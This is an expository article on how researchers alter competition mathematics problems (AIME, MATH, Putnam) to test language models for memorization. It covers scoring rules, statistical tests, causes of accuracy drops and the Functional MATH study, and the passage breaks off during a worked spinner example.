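# Functional and Perturbed Variants of Competition Mathematics Benchmarks

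## Competition problems as tests, and what a variant is

Mathematics competitions supply many of the problems researchers use to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Contest problems are hard, most of those in use have a single definite answer, and decades' worth are on the web with their solutions. This makes a test easy to assemble, but its scores are hard to interpret because models train on text from the web and may have seen the problems already. Researchers therefore change the numbers, rename the variables, reword the text or alter a condition, and then check whether a model that solves the *original* (the problem as first published) also solves the altered version, the *variant*. The *drop* is accuracy on originals minus accuracy on their variants, in percentage points. Memorization is one possible cause of a drop, but there are others.

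### The contests

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs a series of American school contests that begins with the AMC 10 and AMC 12. It invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two exams each year, AIME I and AIME II, and the median contestant got 6 questions right on each in 2026. The 30 problems from a year's two exams are a common test for models.

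The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is the level above the AIME. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. The top performers compete for places on the US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school pupils from more than 100 countries also attempt six problems. The Putnam competition is for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. It has twelve problems worth 10 points each, and the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120.

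Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) built the MATH dataset, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, from 12,500 problems in the AMC 10, the AMC 12, the AIME and similar contests. Each problem has a written solution, and 7,500 are for training and 5,000 for testing. They sorted the problems into seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, precalculus) and five levels of difficulty. The first problems in a contest for younger pupils are typically level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. To measure human performance, they gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic errors.

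The models of 2021 got between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH right, and Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that reaching 40% by size alone would take around 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Other improvements raised scores much faster. By early 2025, when *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered MATH problems, the best models scored above 90%, and the paper used only level 5 problems. Models have since come to answer nearly all AIME problems correctly too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three models between 97.1% and 99.2% on AIME 2026, and *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) recorded 30 right answers out of 30 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks for their AI systems at the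 IMO of July 2026, where seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

The IMO organisers released the problems to the companies only after the contestants had sat the exam. Memory of those particular problems therefore cannot explain the scores, and the strongest models must be doing more than reciting. It is still unclear how much memory contributes to scores on *old* problems, such as those in MATH, and how much it contributed for the weaker models on which most of the published drops were measured.

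### Checking an answer

A small problem, invented here for illustration, will serve for the rest of the section:

> Positive integers x and y satisfy x + y = 10. Find the largest possible value of xy.

The answer is 25, from x = y = 5. A model under test typically writes out some working and then puts its final answer inside \boxed{}, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula. A checking program ignores everything outside the box and compares the contents with the reference answer. Checking AIME answers takes little more than this. The scorer in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, which is public evaluation code, removes the box and compares two numbers.

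MATH answers can be fractions, matrices or polynomials, and the same value can often be written in several ways. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignore spaces, make units optional, and count 4(x+1)(x−1) and 4(x−1)(x+1) as the same answer. Huang and colleagues clean up the text in a similar way, then use sympy, a computer algebra library, to test whether the two expressions are mathematically equal. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses exact match for the AIME but mathematical equivalence for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, whose answers often contain roots and fractions.

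Graders also differ in how they extract the answer from a reply. Moon's program accepts only an explicit final "Answer: N" and does not fall back on an earlier, better-formatted answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses the last number in the reply if it finds no better candidate. If 25 is correct, a reply that ends with "so the largest product is 25" is therefore marked correct under Golsefid's rule but not under Moon's.

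Proofs can't be graded by matching strings, so someone has to read and score each argument. On the Putnam, a complete solution earns 10 points, a nearly complete one 9, and a promising start often 1. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, shows how much work this takes. For the 2025 Putnam, the organisers agreed to let the official jury grade six sets of model solutions. For the 2026 USAMO, a panel of language models graded first, and the MathArena team then reviewed every solution by hand because model judges have known biases, such as favouring their own output. This is impractical for thousands of altered problems, so variants mostly rely on final answers. Even Putnam-AXIOM, which changes the variable names and constants in Putnam problems, does so.

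A boxed answer does not show how the solver found it. One solver might reach 25 by noticing that xy = 25 − (x − y)²/4, which is largest when x = y. Another might list the products 1·9, 2·8, 3·7, 4·6 and 5·5. A third might apply the rule that equal numbers give the largest product without asking why, and a fourth might simply remember that the answer to this question is 25.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways of reaching an answer, which a single accuracy figure combines. *Memorisation* is near-exact retrieval of training text, and it works only when changes to the question are slight. *Comprehension*, a term the paper uses in an unusual sense, is learned association that still works after paraphrase and minor changes, like the habit about equal numbers. The paper reserves *reasoning* for a search in which each step, and the decision to stop,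 depends on the results of earlier steps.

A model that repeats a mistake in the answer key may have memorized the answer, but it may also have made the same mistake on its own. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava et al., 2024) gives the example of a MATH item that asks for all solutions of √(3x+6) = x+2. The correct answer is −2 and 1, but the paper's copy of the key had only 1, and some models answered 1. A model could get that answer without having seen the key, by dividing both sides by √(x+2) and losing the root −2.

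Output length is a better clue. Moon noticed that a Claude Sonnet model, on its low-effort setting, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), which leaves no room for hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems at the same positions in AIME 2026. AIME problems get harder through the exam, so problems at the same position should be similar in difficulty, but they are still different problems, and there are only two pairs. Moon claims only that the contrast is "retrieval-like".

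### How problems get into training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close copies in a model's training data. Contest problems get there easily, often without any intent to cheat. Contestants post and discuss solutions on the Art of Problem Solving forums, and developers collect those forums because they make good training material. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes one such collection of 540,000 problems and mentions two more from the same forums, of 650,000 and 68,000 problems.

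Training data can contain most of the problems from older contests. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) found 53 of 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 in the training problems of DAPO, a public recipe for training models to reason. After those and two others were removed, 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023 remained. All 60 from 2024 and 2025 remained, but the check covered only that paper's own training and validation data, and other models are trained on different data.

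The usual check for contamination looks for long runs of identical tokens in the test and in the training data. Suppose the training data contain this: "You split 10 coins into two piles, neither of them empty, and multiply the pile sizes. The largest product is 25." It gives away the small problem above completely and shares no run of words with it. A Chinese translation might keep the formula x + y = 10, but that string is so short and so common that no search would flag it. Srivastava and colleagues list further leaks of this sort:

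- Developers buy or generate synthetic practice problems, which another model writes, and that model may itself have trained on the test.
- They start from weights that someone else trained, on data they cannot trace.
- Later rounds of tuning reward preferred answers, and in the extreme case a model could drift towards the right answer to a fixed question through feedback alone.

Nwadike and colleagues add a milder form, *task contamination*, in which the model has seen many problems of the same type but not the test items themselves. They suggest that after three such questions the fourth may still take some thought, but after 10,000 the next one is closer to muscle memory. Whether this should count against a model is debatable, since human contestants also prepare this way.

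A problem published after a model's *training cutoff*, the date after which nothing published entered its training data, cannot have leaked into that data, so using new problems is a more reliable defence than any search. Moon chose the February 2026 AIME for this reason but called the gap between cutoff and contest narrow, because Anthropic gave January 2026 as the model's cutoff. The protection also ends once the next generation of models trains on the new contest. Variants make it possible to keep using old problems.

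### The kinds of variant

The small problem about x and y can change in four ways that matter for what follows.

| Kind | Text | Answer | Does "make them equal" still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive integers x and y satisfy x + y = 10. Find the largest possible value of xy. | 25 | yes |
| Renaming | Positive integers m and k satisfy m + k = 10. Find the largest possible value of mk. | 25 | yes |
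| Rewording | You split 10 coins into two piles, neither of them empty, and multiply the pile sizes. What is the largest product you can get? | 25 | yes |
| Constant change | Positive integers x and y satisfy x + y = 14. Find the largest possible value of xy. | 49 | yes |
| Hard perturbation | Positive integers x and y satisfy x + y = 10. Find the largest possible value of x^y. | 4,096 | no, it gives 3,125 |

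Renaming symbols and rewording a problem change neither the mathematics nor the answer. A failure on such a variant is hard to excuse, since it is no harder than the original. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because a model that recognizes the original problem can still recall the answer.

Changing a constant closes that gap by changing the answer. It does nothing against a model that remembers the steps and only has to substitute 14 for 10. Whoever automates the change also has to restrict it to even sums. If the new sum were 11, halving it would give 5.5, which is not an integer, and the right answer would be 5·6 = 30 by a slightly different argument. Srivastava and colleagues, who rewrote MATH problems as programs, say that a person must spot such unstated constraints. For the problem here, the program would draw an even number S, print the question with S in place of 10, and return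 S²/4 as the answer. That program is a *functional variant*. Running a set of such programs once produces a *snapshot*, a concrete list of questions to put to a model. A *static benchmark* keeps the same questions from one evaluation to the next.

The hard perturbation changes little of the text, replacing the product xy with the power x^y. Unlike the product, the power is not symmetric in x and y, so the argument for equal numbers no longer works, and the best choice is 4^6. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the term, require that the original method fail on the altered problem and that the text stay as close to the original as possible. They name the loss of symmetry as one way to make the method fail. An answer of 3,125 is some evidence that a model used the original method, which gives 5^5.

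Whether a change counts as a constant change or a hard perturbation depends on the method used to solve the problem. A solver who lists all the pairs can handle x^y the same way, only with bigger numbers. Changing the sum from 10 to 10,000 instead makes listing impractical, but the habit about equal numbers still works. Huang and colleagues use very large numbers to make hard perturbations of problems that could originally be solved by brute force, and they deny the models a code interpreter because a short search program would make many of their problems trivial.

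Most of these alterations have already been tested on grade-school word problems. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic generated new versions of such problems from templates and found that adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. In 2026, Golsefid tested two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same 100 seed problems. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the current best. They were barely affected by rewording, typing errors, odd formatting or irrelevant sentences, but they still had trouble with conflicting instructions and with questions that had an impossible premise. On the latter, they nearly always calculated a number instead of pointing out the problem.

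## How a drop is measured and what can cause it

A model that solves 80% of the original problems and 60% of their variants has a drop of 20 percentage points. The *relative drop* is this difference divided by accuracy on the originals, which gives 20/80, or 25%. Papers report both, often with the same percent sign, and the choice can reverse which of two models has the larger drop. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) introduces PutnamGAP, a benchmark of altered Putnam problems. When the constants were changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 14.9 points and GPT-4o-mini's by only 2.6. But GPT-4o-mini had solved only about 4% of the originals, so its relative drop was 60%, compared with 19% for Gemini.

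A model that scores near zero on the originals can't lose many points, however fragile it is. A strong model's drop can also be small, because memorization raises its score only on problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of the originals without memorization and has memorized the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over the problems it could and couldn't otherwise solve. It scores *s* + *c*(1 − *s*) on the originals and *s* on equally hard variants with new answers, so its drop is *c*(1 − *s*). If it has memorized half the answers, the drop is 25 points at *s* = 50% but only 5 points at *s* = 90%. The same amount of contamination therefore becomes harder to detect as models improve, and a small drop from a strong model may only mean that it could solve most of the memorized problems anyway.

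### Several versions of one problem

With several variants of each problem, the drop also depends on the scoring rule. Let x₁, …, x_K be 1 for each version the model solves and 0 for each it misses. *Average scoring* gives the problem (x₁ + … + x_K)/K, and *strict scoring* gives it x₁ · x₂ · … · x_K, which is 1 only if the model solves every version. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) uses up to five variants of each AMC and AIME problem and reports both scores. It recommends strict scoring, on the grounds that a model that understands a problem should solve it whatever the numbers are. For example, DAPO-Qwen-32B solved 51.7% of AIME 2024. On the variants it scored 50.9% under average scoring, a drop of 0.8 points, and 29.8% under strict scoring, a drop of 21.9 points.

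Srivastava and colleagues use a strict rule that includes the original. Their *functional accuracy* is the share of problems that a model solves in the static form and in all *k* snapshots, and their *reasoning gap* is the percentage decrease from static to functional accuracy:

> gap = (static accuracy − functional accuracy) / static accuracy

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* interprets a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as full memorization. Of the models tested, GPT-4 had the smallest gap, 58%.

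This interpretation fails for an erratic model. A model that has memorized nothing and solves every version of every problem with probability 0.8, independently each time, has a static accuracy of 80%. To get credit with three snapshots, it has to succeed four times in a row. The probability of that is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so its gap is 49%. A steady model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the others has the same static accuracy but a gap of zero. A model that can really solve 41% of the problems and has memorized only the published answers to another 39% has the same gap as the erratic one.

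| Model | Static accuracy | Average accuracy on snapshots | Functional accuracy (3 snapshots) | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 80% | 41% | 49% |
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Memorizing | 80% | 41% | 41% | 49% |

Average scoring distinguishes the erratic model from the memorizing one because only the memorizing model's score drops. Varying the number of snapshots also distinguishes them. The erratic model's gap is 20% with one snapshot, 36% with two and 49% with three, and it keeps growing as more are added. The memorizing model's gap stays at 49% however many snapshots are used. Srivastava and colleagues measured gaps that were close to their final values with one snapshot and hardly rose after the second, so this simple kind of erratic behaviour can't explain most of what they measured. The flat curve doesn't establish memorization, though, because snapshots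 that are harder than the originals would also produce it.

They also argue that a model is very unlikely to solve four versions of a problem by chance. This is a good reason to count consistent success as ability, but it gives no reason to count inconsistent success as memorization.

Yao and colleagues' strict drop has the same weakness. With five variants, the erratic model would fall from 80% to 33%, because it has to solve the original only once but must solve all five variants. Running the original five times and scoring those runs strictly as well would give a fairer baseline. Strict scores are still useful for judging how reliable a model is, but they are a poor measure of contamination.

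Hao and colleagues add a robustness index, which they describe as a mean over problems. A problem that the model solves in the original but not in the variant typically contributes about ½, and any other problem contributes about 1, so the index is roughly one minus half the share of problems lost. Problems solved only in the variant don't offset these losses, so random variation alone pushes the index below 1. Low accuracy on the original problems also distorts the index. GPT-4o-mini gets 0.988 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.932, and Hao and colleagues warn that a high value for a weak model reflects how few correct answers it had to lose.

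### Paired comparison

Each variant has an original, so researchers can compare a model's results problem by problem. If the model solves only the original in *a* of *n* pairs and only the variant in *b*, the drop is (*a* − *b*)/*n*. If the alteration made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

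Hao and colleagues applied it to ALG514, a set of 514 algebra word problems, after replacing the variable names with strings of unrelated words. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.9%, as the model failed 24 problems it had previously solved and solved 10 it had previously failed. The probability that 34 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly is 0.024, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy fell further when the names were random strings of characters, with 35 problems lost and 13 gained (p = 0.002).

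*TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotionally worded problems, gives an approximate version of the test: χ² = (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For 24 and 10, χ² is 5.8, or 5.0 with the small correction that Hao and colleagues use.

The pairing matters here because an unpaired test, which treats the two percentages as scores on unrelated sets of 514 problems, would give an inconclusive p-value of about 0.10. For the main PutnamGAP results, Hao and colleagues name McNemar's test in the text but an unpaired test in the appendix, so it is unclear which test produced their significance marks.

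A string of unrelated nouns is unlikely to make algebra easier, so most of the ten gains are probably due to chance, and a similar number of the 24 losses probably are too.

### Many snapshots, few problems

A score averaged over thousands of program-generated questions can be less precise than the number of questions suggests. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) produced 50 snapshots from 100 grade-school problems, compared the 50 scores with accuracy on the 100 originals, and found a significant difference for nearly every model. But the significance test treated accuracy on the originals as an exact number. At 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The snapshots also aren't independent. All 50 come from the same 100 templates, so a model that can't handle one template will tend to fail on it 50 times.

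ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* repeated the comparison, accounting for uncertainty in both scores. Of 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. This analysis had only total scores, so it couldn't pair the problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, which let them pair the problems. They repeatedly drew random samples of whole templates, which keeps the versions of a problem together and accounts for the uncertainty from having only 100 problems. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect, before any correction for testing multiple models.

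The AIME has only 30 problems a year, which gives a standard error of about 7 points at 80% accuracy. Many published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Yao and colleagues resample a model's replies to a fixed set of problems, so their standard deviations describe how much the model's score would vary if it took the same test again. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite AIME problems as programs, and they calculate their intervals across 16 models. On AIME 2024 they report a mean drop of 14.2 points, with an interval from 11.4 to 17.0. If the rewriting had accidentally made three of the 30 problems unsolvable, every model that could solve those originals would lose 10 points, and the interval across models would still be narrow. An interval has to come from resampling the problems to cover other problems of the same kind. *TEMPER* resamples its problems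 10,000 times for each result.

Testing many models also raises the risk of false alarms. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems that ask for a construction, compared 12 models on its problems and on reworded versions. The score of o1-mini dropped by 4.0 points with a margin of 3.6, which would be significant if it were the only model tested. But 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. After the paper divides the threshold by 12, the o1-mini drop is no longer significant.

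### What can cause a drop

Even a statistically solid drop can have several causes, and more than one can act on the same problem.

| Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model recalls the answer | Little or no drop if the answer stays the same. A large drop if it changes, with the old answer among the wrong replies. No such drop on problems the model can't have seen. |
| The model recalls a method and uses it where it fails | Little drop if the original steps still work. A large drop on hard perturbations, with wrong replies that fit the original method. |
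| The variant is a harder instance | A drop on new problems too, and for people. It grows with the amount of calculation and shrinks if the model can run code. |
| The variant or the grader is faulty | Strong models agree with each other and disagree with the answer key. The drop disappears when someone corrects the fault. |
| Results vary from run to run | About as many problems gained as lost, so strict scores fall and average scores don't. The originals vary in the same way when repeated. |
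| The model has trouble reading the altered text | A drop from new names or wording alone, on new problems as well. It shrinks if the model first restores the usual names. |

Wrong answers are often the best evidence of what caused a drop. In the problem from the previous section, the largest product of two positive integers with sum 10 is 25. If the sum changes to 14 and a model still answers 25, it has probably recalled the answer. If it answers 48, which is 6·8, it has made some other mistake.

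Renaming or rewording a problem leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that recalls the answer is still marked correct. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much memorization goes undetected for this reason. They trained four models on 100 grade-school problems in their published wording and used problems they had not leaked as a baseline. Leaking a problem raised accuracy by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that were not in the training data, so comparing the two would reveal only 6 points of the gain. They estimate the hidden share at 76%, with a wide interval of 50% to 113%. The share may differ for ordinary contamination, because training directly on 100 problems is a more concentrated exposure than a forum page somewhere in the training data. Still, a small drop after rewording is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

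Recalling a method is harder to identify. Huang and colleagues describe it as a subtler form of memorization than reciting text. It can cause failures even when only the numbers change. Cheng and colleagues give two examples in which a model solved an AIME problem and then reused part of the solution on a variant where it no longer applied. In one, the model kept assuming a square grid, and in the other it stopped after four cases, as in the original.

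Harder instances can enter a benchmark unintentionally. A post in ICLR Blogposts examined the one template that *GSM-Symbolic* prints in full, a problem about counting toys. The original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. From a separate test of addition, the post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is not far below the model's full drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated effect was 0.8 points.

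Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers were larger across the whole set of 100 templates, not only in this one. They measured a question's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its integers. After they controlled for this load, four of the eight significant effects were no longer significant. For one of the eight models, phi-2, the effect also disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which is the result to expect from a harder instance according to the table.

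Faults in the questions or the grading can make the drop look larger or smaller than it is. Srivastava and colleagues' grader rejected correct answers that a model had left unevaluated, such as C(21,7), and some of their snapshots contained numbers of ten digits or more. But a faulty original makes the drop look smaller, because a strong model fails on it and succeeds on the repaired variant. The error rate also depends on the kind of change. Before repairs, Cheng and colleagues' expert auditors accepted all 209 new variants that kept the original calculation, but only 75% of those that deliberately changed it.

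A limit on reply length can distort scores just as a bad grader can. Opoku and Banahene first allowed 320 tokens per answer, and Qwen2.5-7B was cut off on 30% of the grade-school questions. With 768 tokens, its score on the published wording rose from 71% to 93%. The comparison between originals and paraphrases barely changed, because the limit had affected both about equally, but a variant that needs longer working than its original would lose points.

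Trouble reading the text may also explain part of a drop. Hao and colleagues noticed that many models recovered some accuracy on renamed problems when told to change the names back first. They call this an informal observation that still needs a proper test. If it holds up, those models could do the mathematics but lost points because of the notation. Długosz and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the format of their prompt, which contained eight worked examples. For five of their eight affected models, the effect was no longer significant under any alternative format they tried. They suspect that these models relied partly on the familiar phrasing, but they can't rule out sensitivity to format.

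### Old problems against new ones

Memory of a particular problem is the only cause in the table that depends on when the problem was published. This suggests a control. Researchers take an old contest and one from after the model's training cutoff, alter both by the same procedure, and measure the same model's drop on each. Added difficulty, grading faults and trouble with the text should affect both contests about equally, so subtracting the new drop from the old one removes them:

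> effect of having seen the problems ≈ drop on old problems − drop on new problems

If altering the problems lowers a model's score by 14 points on the old contest and 5 on the new one, the alteration itself accounts for about 5 points of the 14-point drop, and familiarity with the old contest for about 9. Comparing scores on the unaltered problems from the two contests would be less reliable, since one exam may be harder.

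Cheng and colleagues propose this test for future work, and their own data come fairly close to it. Their 16 models' accuracy fell by 14.2 points on AIME 2024 and by 7.1 on AIME 2025, which had been public for a shorter time. The problems from both years had been changed by similar amounts. On Beyond-AIME, 100 problems that are at least as hard but much less widely used, the drop was 1.0 point. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems, accuracy rose slightly, but the models were already at 95% and had little room to benefit from memory.

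This is good evidence that familiarity matters, and the small drop on Beyond-AIME is the strongest part of it. The comparison between the two AIME years is weaker evidence. AIME 2025 had been public for less time but may still have been in the training data, and the 7-point difference is only about two problems out of 30, so it could arise if two of the 2024 problems happened to become harder when rewritten. However, the drop was again about twice as large for 2024 when two other language models wrote the variants, so one unlucky set of rewrites does not explain the difference.

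Doing the control properly takes many problems. Suppose that altering the problems changes whether a model gets them right in a fifth of cases. With 30 problems and one attempt at each version, the standard error is about 8 points for a drop and about 12 points for the difference between two drops. That difference would have to be about 23 points to be statistically significant. More attempts help a little, but the main remedy is to pool several contests, though only a few can be newer than the latest models.

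Another way to estimate the effect of rewriting is to use problems that have never been public. Opoku and Banahene wrote their own and paraphrased them in the same way as the public ones. They treat the measured gap on public problems as the sum of the effects of exposure and rewriting, and use the private problems to estimate the effect of rewriting. Because rewriting may affect scores on private and public problems slightly differently, they widen the interval for the effect of exposure by a margin fixed in advance, 2 points in their main analysis. They had only 40 to 60 private problems for each 200 public ones, and the resulting intervals were 23 to 44 points wide. They recommend using at least as many private problems as public ones.

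Comparing older and newer models on the same problems mixes the effect of exposure with that of ability, because newer models are usually also better. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that grouping models by training cutoff could not isolate contamination in the available data. A stable effect appeared only with a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where models from before and after its release overlapped in ability. Comparing one model's scores on old and new problems avoids differences in ability between models.

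The control works best with variants that have new answers, but even there it doesn't detect every kind of memory. Contests reuse methods from year to year, so a model that applies a familiar method where the method doesn't work may do so on a new contest too. If it does, the subtraction removes that part of the drop as if added difficulty had caused it.

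## MATH problems rewritten as programs

In February 2024, Srivastava and colleagues at the company Consequent AI turned 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into programs, a collection usually called Functional MATH. When they changed the values in the problems, every model they tested failed more than half of the problems it had solved in the original form. The Decoder's *Researchers identify a "reasoning gap" in large AI models* treated this as a sign that models draw their answers from training data. It also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who took the result as support for his view that most language models memorize answers to a fixed set of tasks and interpolate between them. Memorization is only one of several possible causes of these failures.

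### Three functions and a seed

Seven members of the team rewrote the problems by hand, turning each into three Python functions: *inputs* draws new random values, *problem* puts them into the question text, and *solution* calculates the correct answer from the same values.

One of the printed examples starts from a question about the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not next to each other when its letters are shuffled at random. In a word of *n* letters with exactly two E's, the E's can occupy n(n − 1)/2 equally likely pairs of places, and n − 1 of these pairs are adjacent. The E's are therefore together with probability 2/n and apart with probability (n − 2)/n. SIXTEEN has seven letters, so the answer is 5/7.

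The *inputs* function generates a string of 6 to 16 letters, such as QTEEMVRKA, that contains EE and no other E. The *problem* function replaces SIXTEEN with this string. For QTEEMVRKA, *solution* counts nine letters and returns 7/9. Whoever wrote the program had to notice that the formula needs exactly two E's, a condition the original question never states.

The random draws depend on a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. Srivastava and colleagues computed each seed from a month and year, such as "Dec-2023", and the text of the original problem. Running all the programs for one month produces a snapshot in the same format as MATH, so existing test software can use it unchanged. They published snapshots for October, November and December 2023 and kept the programs private.

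Every snapshot was meant to need the same reasoning as the original, with different steps. The SIXTEEN program nearly achieves this. The solution supplied with MATH counts arrangements, which is simple because the other five letters of SIXTEEN are all different. In a random string of 16 letters, some other letter is almost certain to repeat, so a solver who counts arrangements needs an extra step to correct for the repeats, even though the correction cancels out. The solver also has to count the letters of a meaningless string, which is awkward for a model that reads tokens instead of single letters.

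GPT-4 solved the original problem and one of its three snapshots. That single success is weak evidence of a general method, because the remembered answer 5/7 is still correct whenever the string has seven letters, as SIXTEEN does. About one string in eleven has seven letters, so the chance that at least one of three snapshots has such a string is about 25%.

### Thirteen models

The study tested 13 models from 2023. Four were available only through their developers' services, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The other nine had downloadable weights, including Meta's Llama 2 70B. The prompts were few-shot (a few examples came before the question) and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Each model had one attempt at each question.

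The team converted only the problems that at least one model had solved in their original form. The study's strict scoring gives credit only if a model also solves the original, so the remaining problems couldn't have earned any model credit. Skipping them saved about 3,000 conversions, but it ties the data to one generation of models, since a stronger model would solve many originals for which no program exists. The scoring also gives no credit when a model gets a problem wrong as published and right with new numbers, so gains never offset losses.

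The reasoning gap, the percentage of a model's solved originals that it fails under strict scoring, ranged from 58.35% for GPT-4 to 80.31%. The models with downloadable weights solved between 1.86% and 12.28% of the originals, and between 0.52% and 4.34% under strict scoring. At the lower end, that is a drop from about 93 problems to 26. Only 19 problems were solved in every snapshot by at least half of these models, and they were very simple, such as rounding a number or multiplying 3.72 by 1,000.

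Gaps grew with problem difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that models reason through the easy problems and rely more on memory for the hard ones. But a model that had memorized nothing could show the same pattern, because harder problems usually have more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake when the numbers are new.

The results by subject are also ambiguous. Gaps were smallest in prealgebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, which the study describes as the easiest subjects in the dataset. That description is odd for precalculus, which students take after algebra. Gaps in the two more advanced subjects may also be small because many of their problems are purely symbolic and have no numbers to change. The team left such problems as they were, so they are unlikely to produce a gap.

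### What GPT-4's score is made of

Unchanged problems have a large effect on the headline figure. GPT-4 solved 1,299 original problems (26.0% of MATH) and still solved 541 of them (10.8% of MATH) in the snapshots. For 239 of those 541, the snapshots were identical to the original question. Some of these problems were already as general as they could be, and others were too specific to vary. Excluding unchanged problems gives a better estimate of how changing a problem affected GPT-4's performance.

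| | Originals solved | Also solved in all three snapshots | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 1,299 | 541 | 58.4% |
| Problems the team could not vary | 239 | 239 | 0% |
| Problems with new values | 1,060 | 302 | 71.5% |

The calculation assumes that GPT-4 solved every unchanged problem each time it was repeated. If it failed some repeats, there were fewer than 1,060 problems with new values, and the gap on those is somewhat below 71.5%. Either way, the published figure understates how often GPT-4 failed after a change. The other models' gaps probably have the same bias, but the paper gives this breakdown only for GPT-4.

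Strict scoring widens the gap because a mistake on any version of a problem counts as failing the whole problem. If GPT-4 had lost problems only through inconsistency, with the same chance of success on every new version, a gap of 58% with three snapshots would have been only about 28% with one. The measured gap was close to its final value from the first snapshot, so inconsistency can explain only part of the loss.

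Srivastava and colleagues sorted the 302 varied problems that GPT-4 solved by the kind of thinking they seemed to need. Simple calculation accounted for 108, and turning a sentence into an equation for another 48. They subjectively judged 15 of the 302 to be highly surprising. In one, the task is to find the largest value of (x + y)² when x² + y² = 1. GPT-4 solved every version of this problem, although the solution requires an inequality that the question does not mention.

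Another of the 15 problems asks the solver to remove the square root from the denominator of a fraction. Its answer key contains a stray typesetting command that only tightens the spacing, and GPT-4's output contained the same command with the new numbers. The model had evidently learned something about how MATH answers are written, perhaps from the training problems, which developers may use freely. So passing every snapshot doesn't rule out exposure to the benchmark, and in this case exposure seems to have helped the model pass.

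Failures can be equally hard to interpret. One MATH problem takes Euler's polynomial p(n) = n² − n + 41 and asks for the smallest positive n at which p(n) and p(n + 1) share a factor greater than 1. Any common factor divides their difference, 2n. Since p(n) is always odd, a common prime factor must divide n, and therefore also 41, so the answer is 41. Some models gave this answer, but none solved the snapshots. They may have remembered it, or guessed it because 41 is the most conspicuous number in the question. Guessing the constant would still work if 41 were replaced by another odd prime, but not if it were replaced by 15, which makes the answer 3. The failures are good evidence that no model had worked the problem out, but they don't show whether the models remembered the answer or guessed it.

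### A spinner with too many sections

The other program printed in full shows how a conversion can go wrong. The original problem has two spinners, one with four equal sections labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other with five labelled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The solver has to find the probability that the product of the two spins is a two-digit even number. All the labels on the second spinner are odd, so the first has to land on 2 or 4. Seven of the ten products this allows have two digits, so the answer is 7/20.

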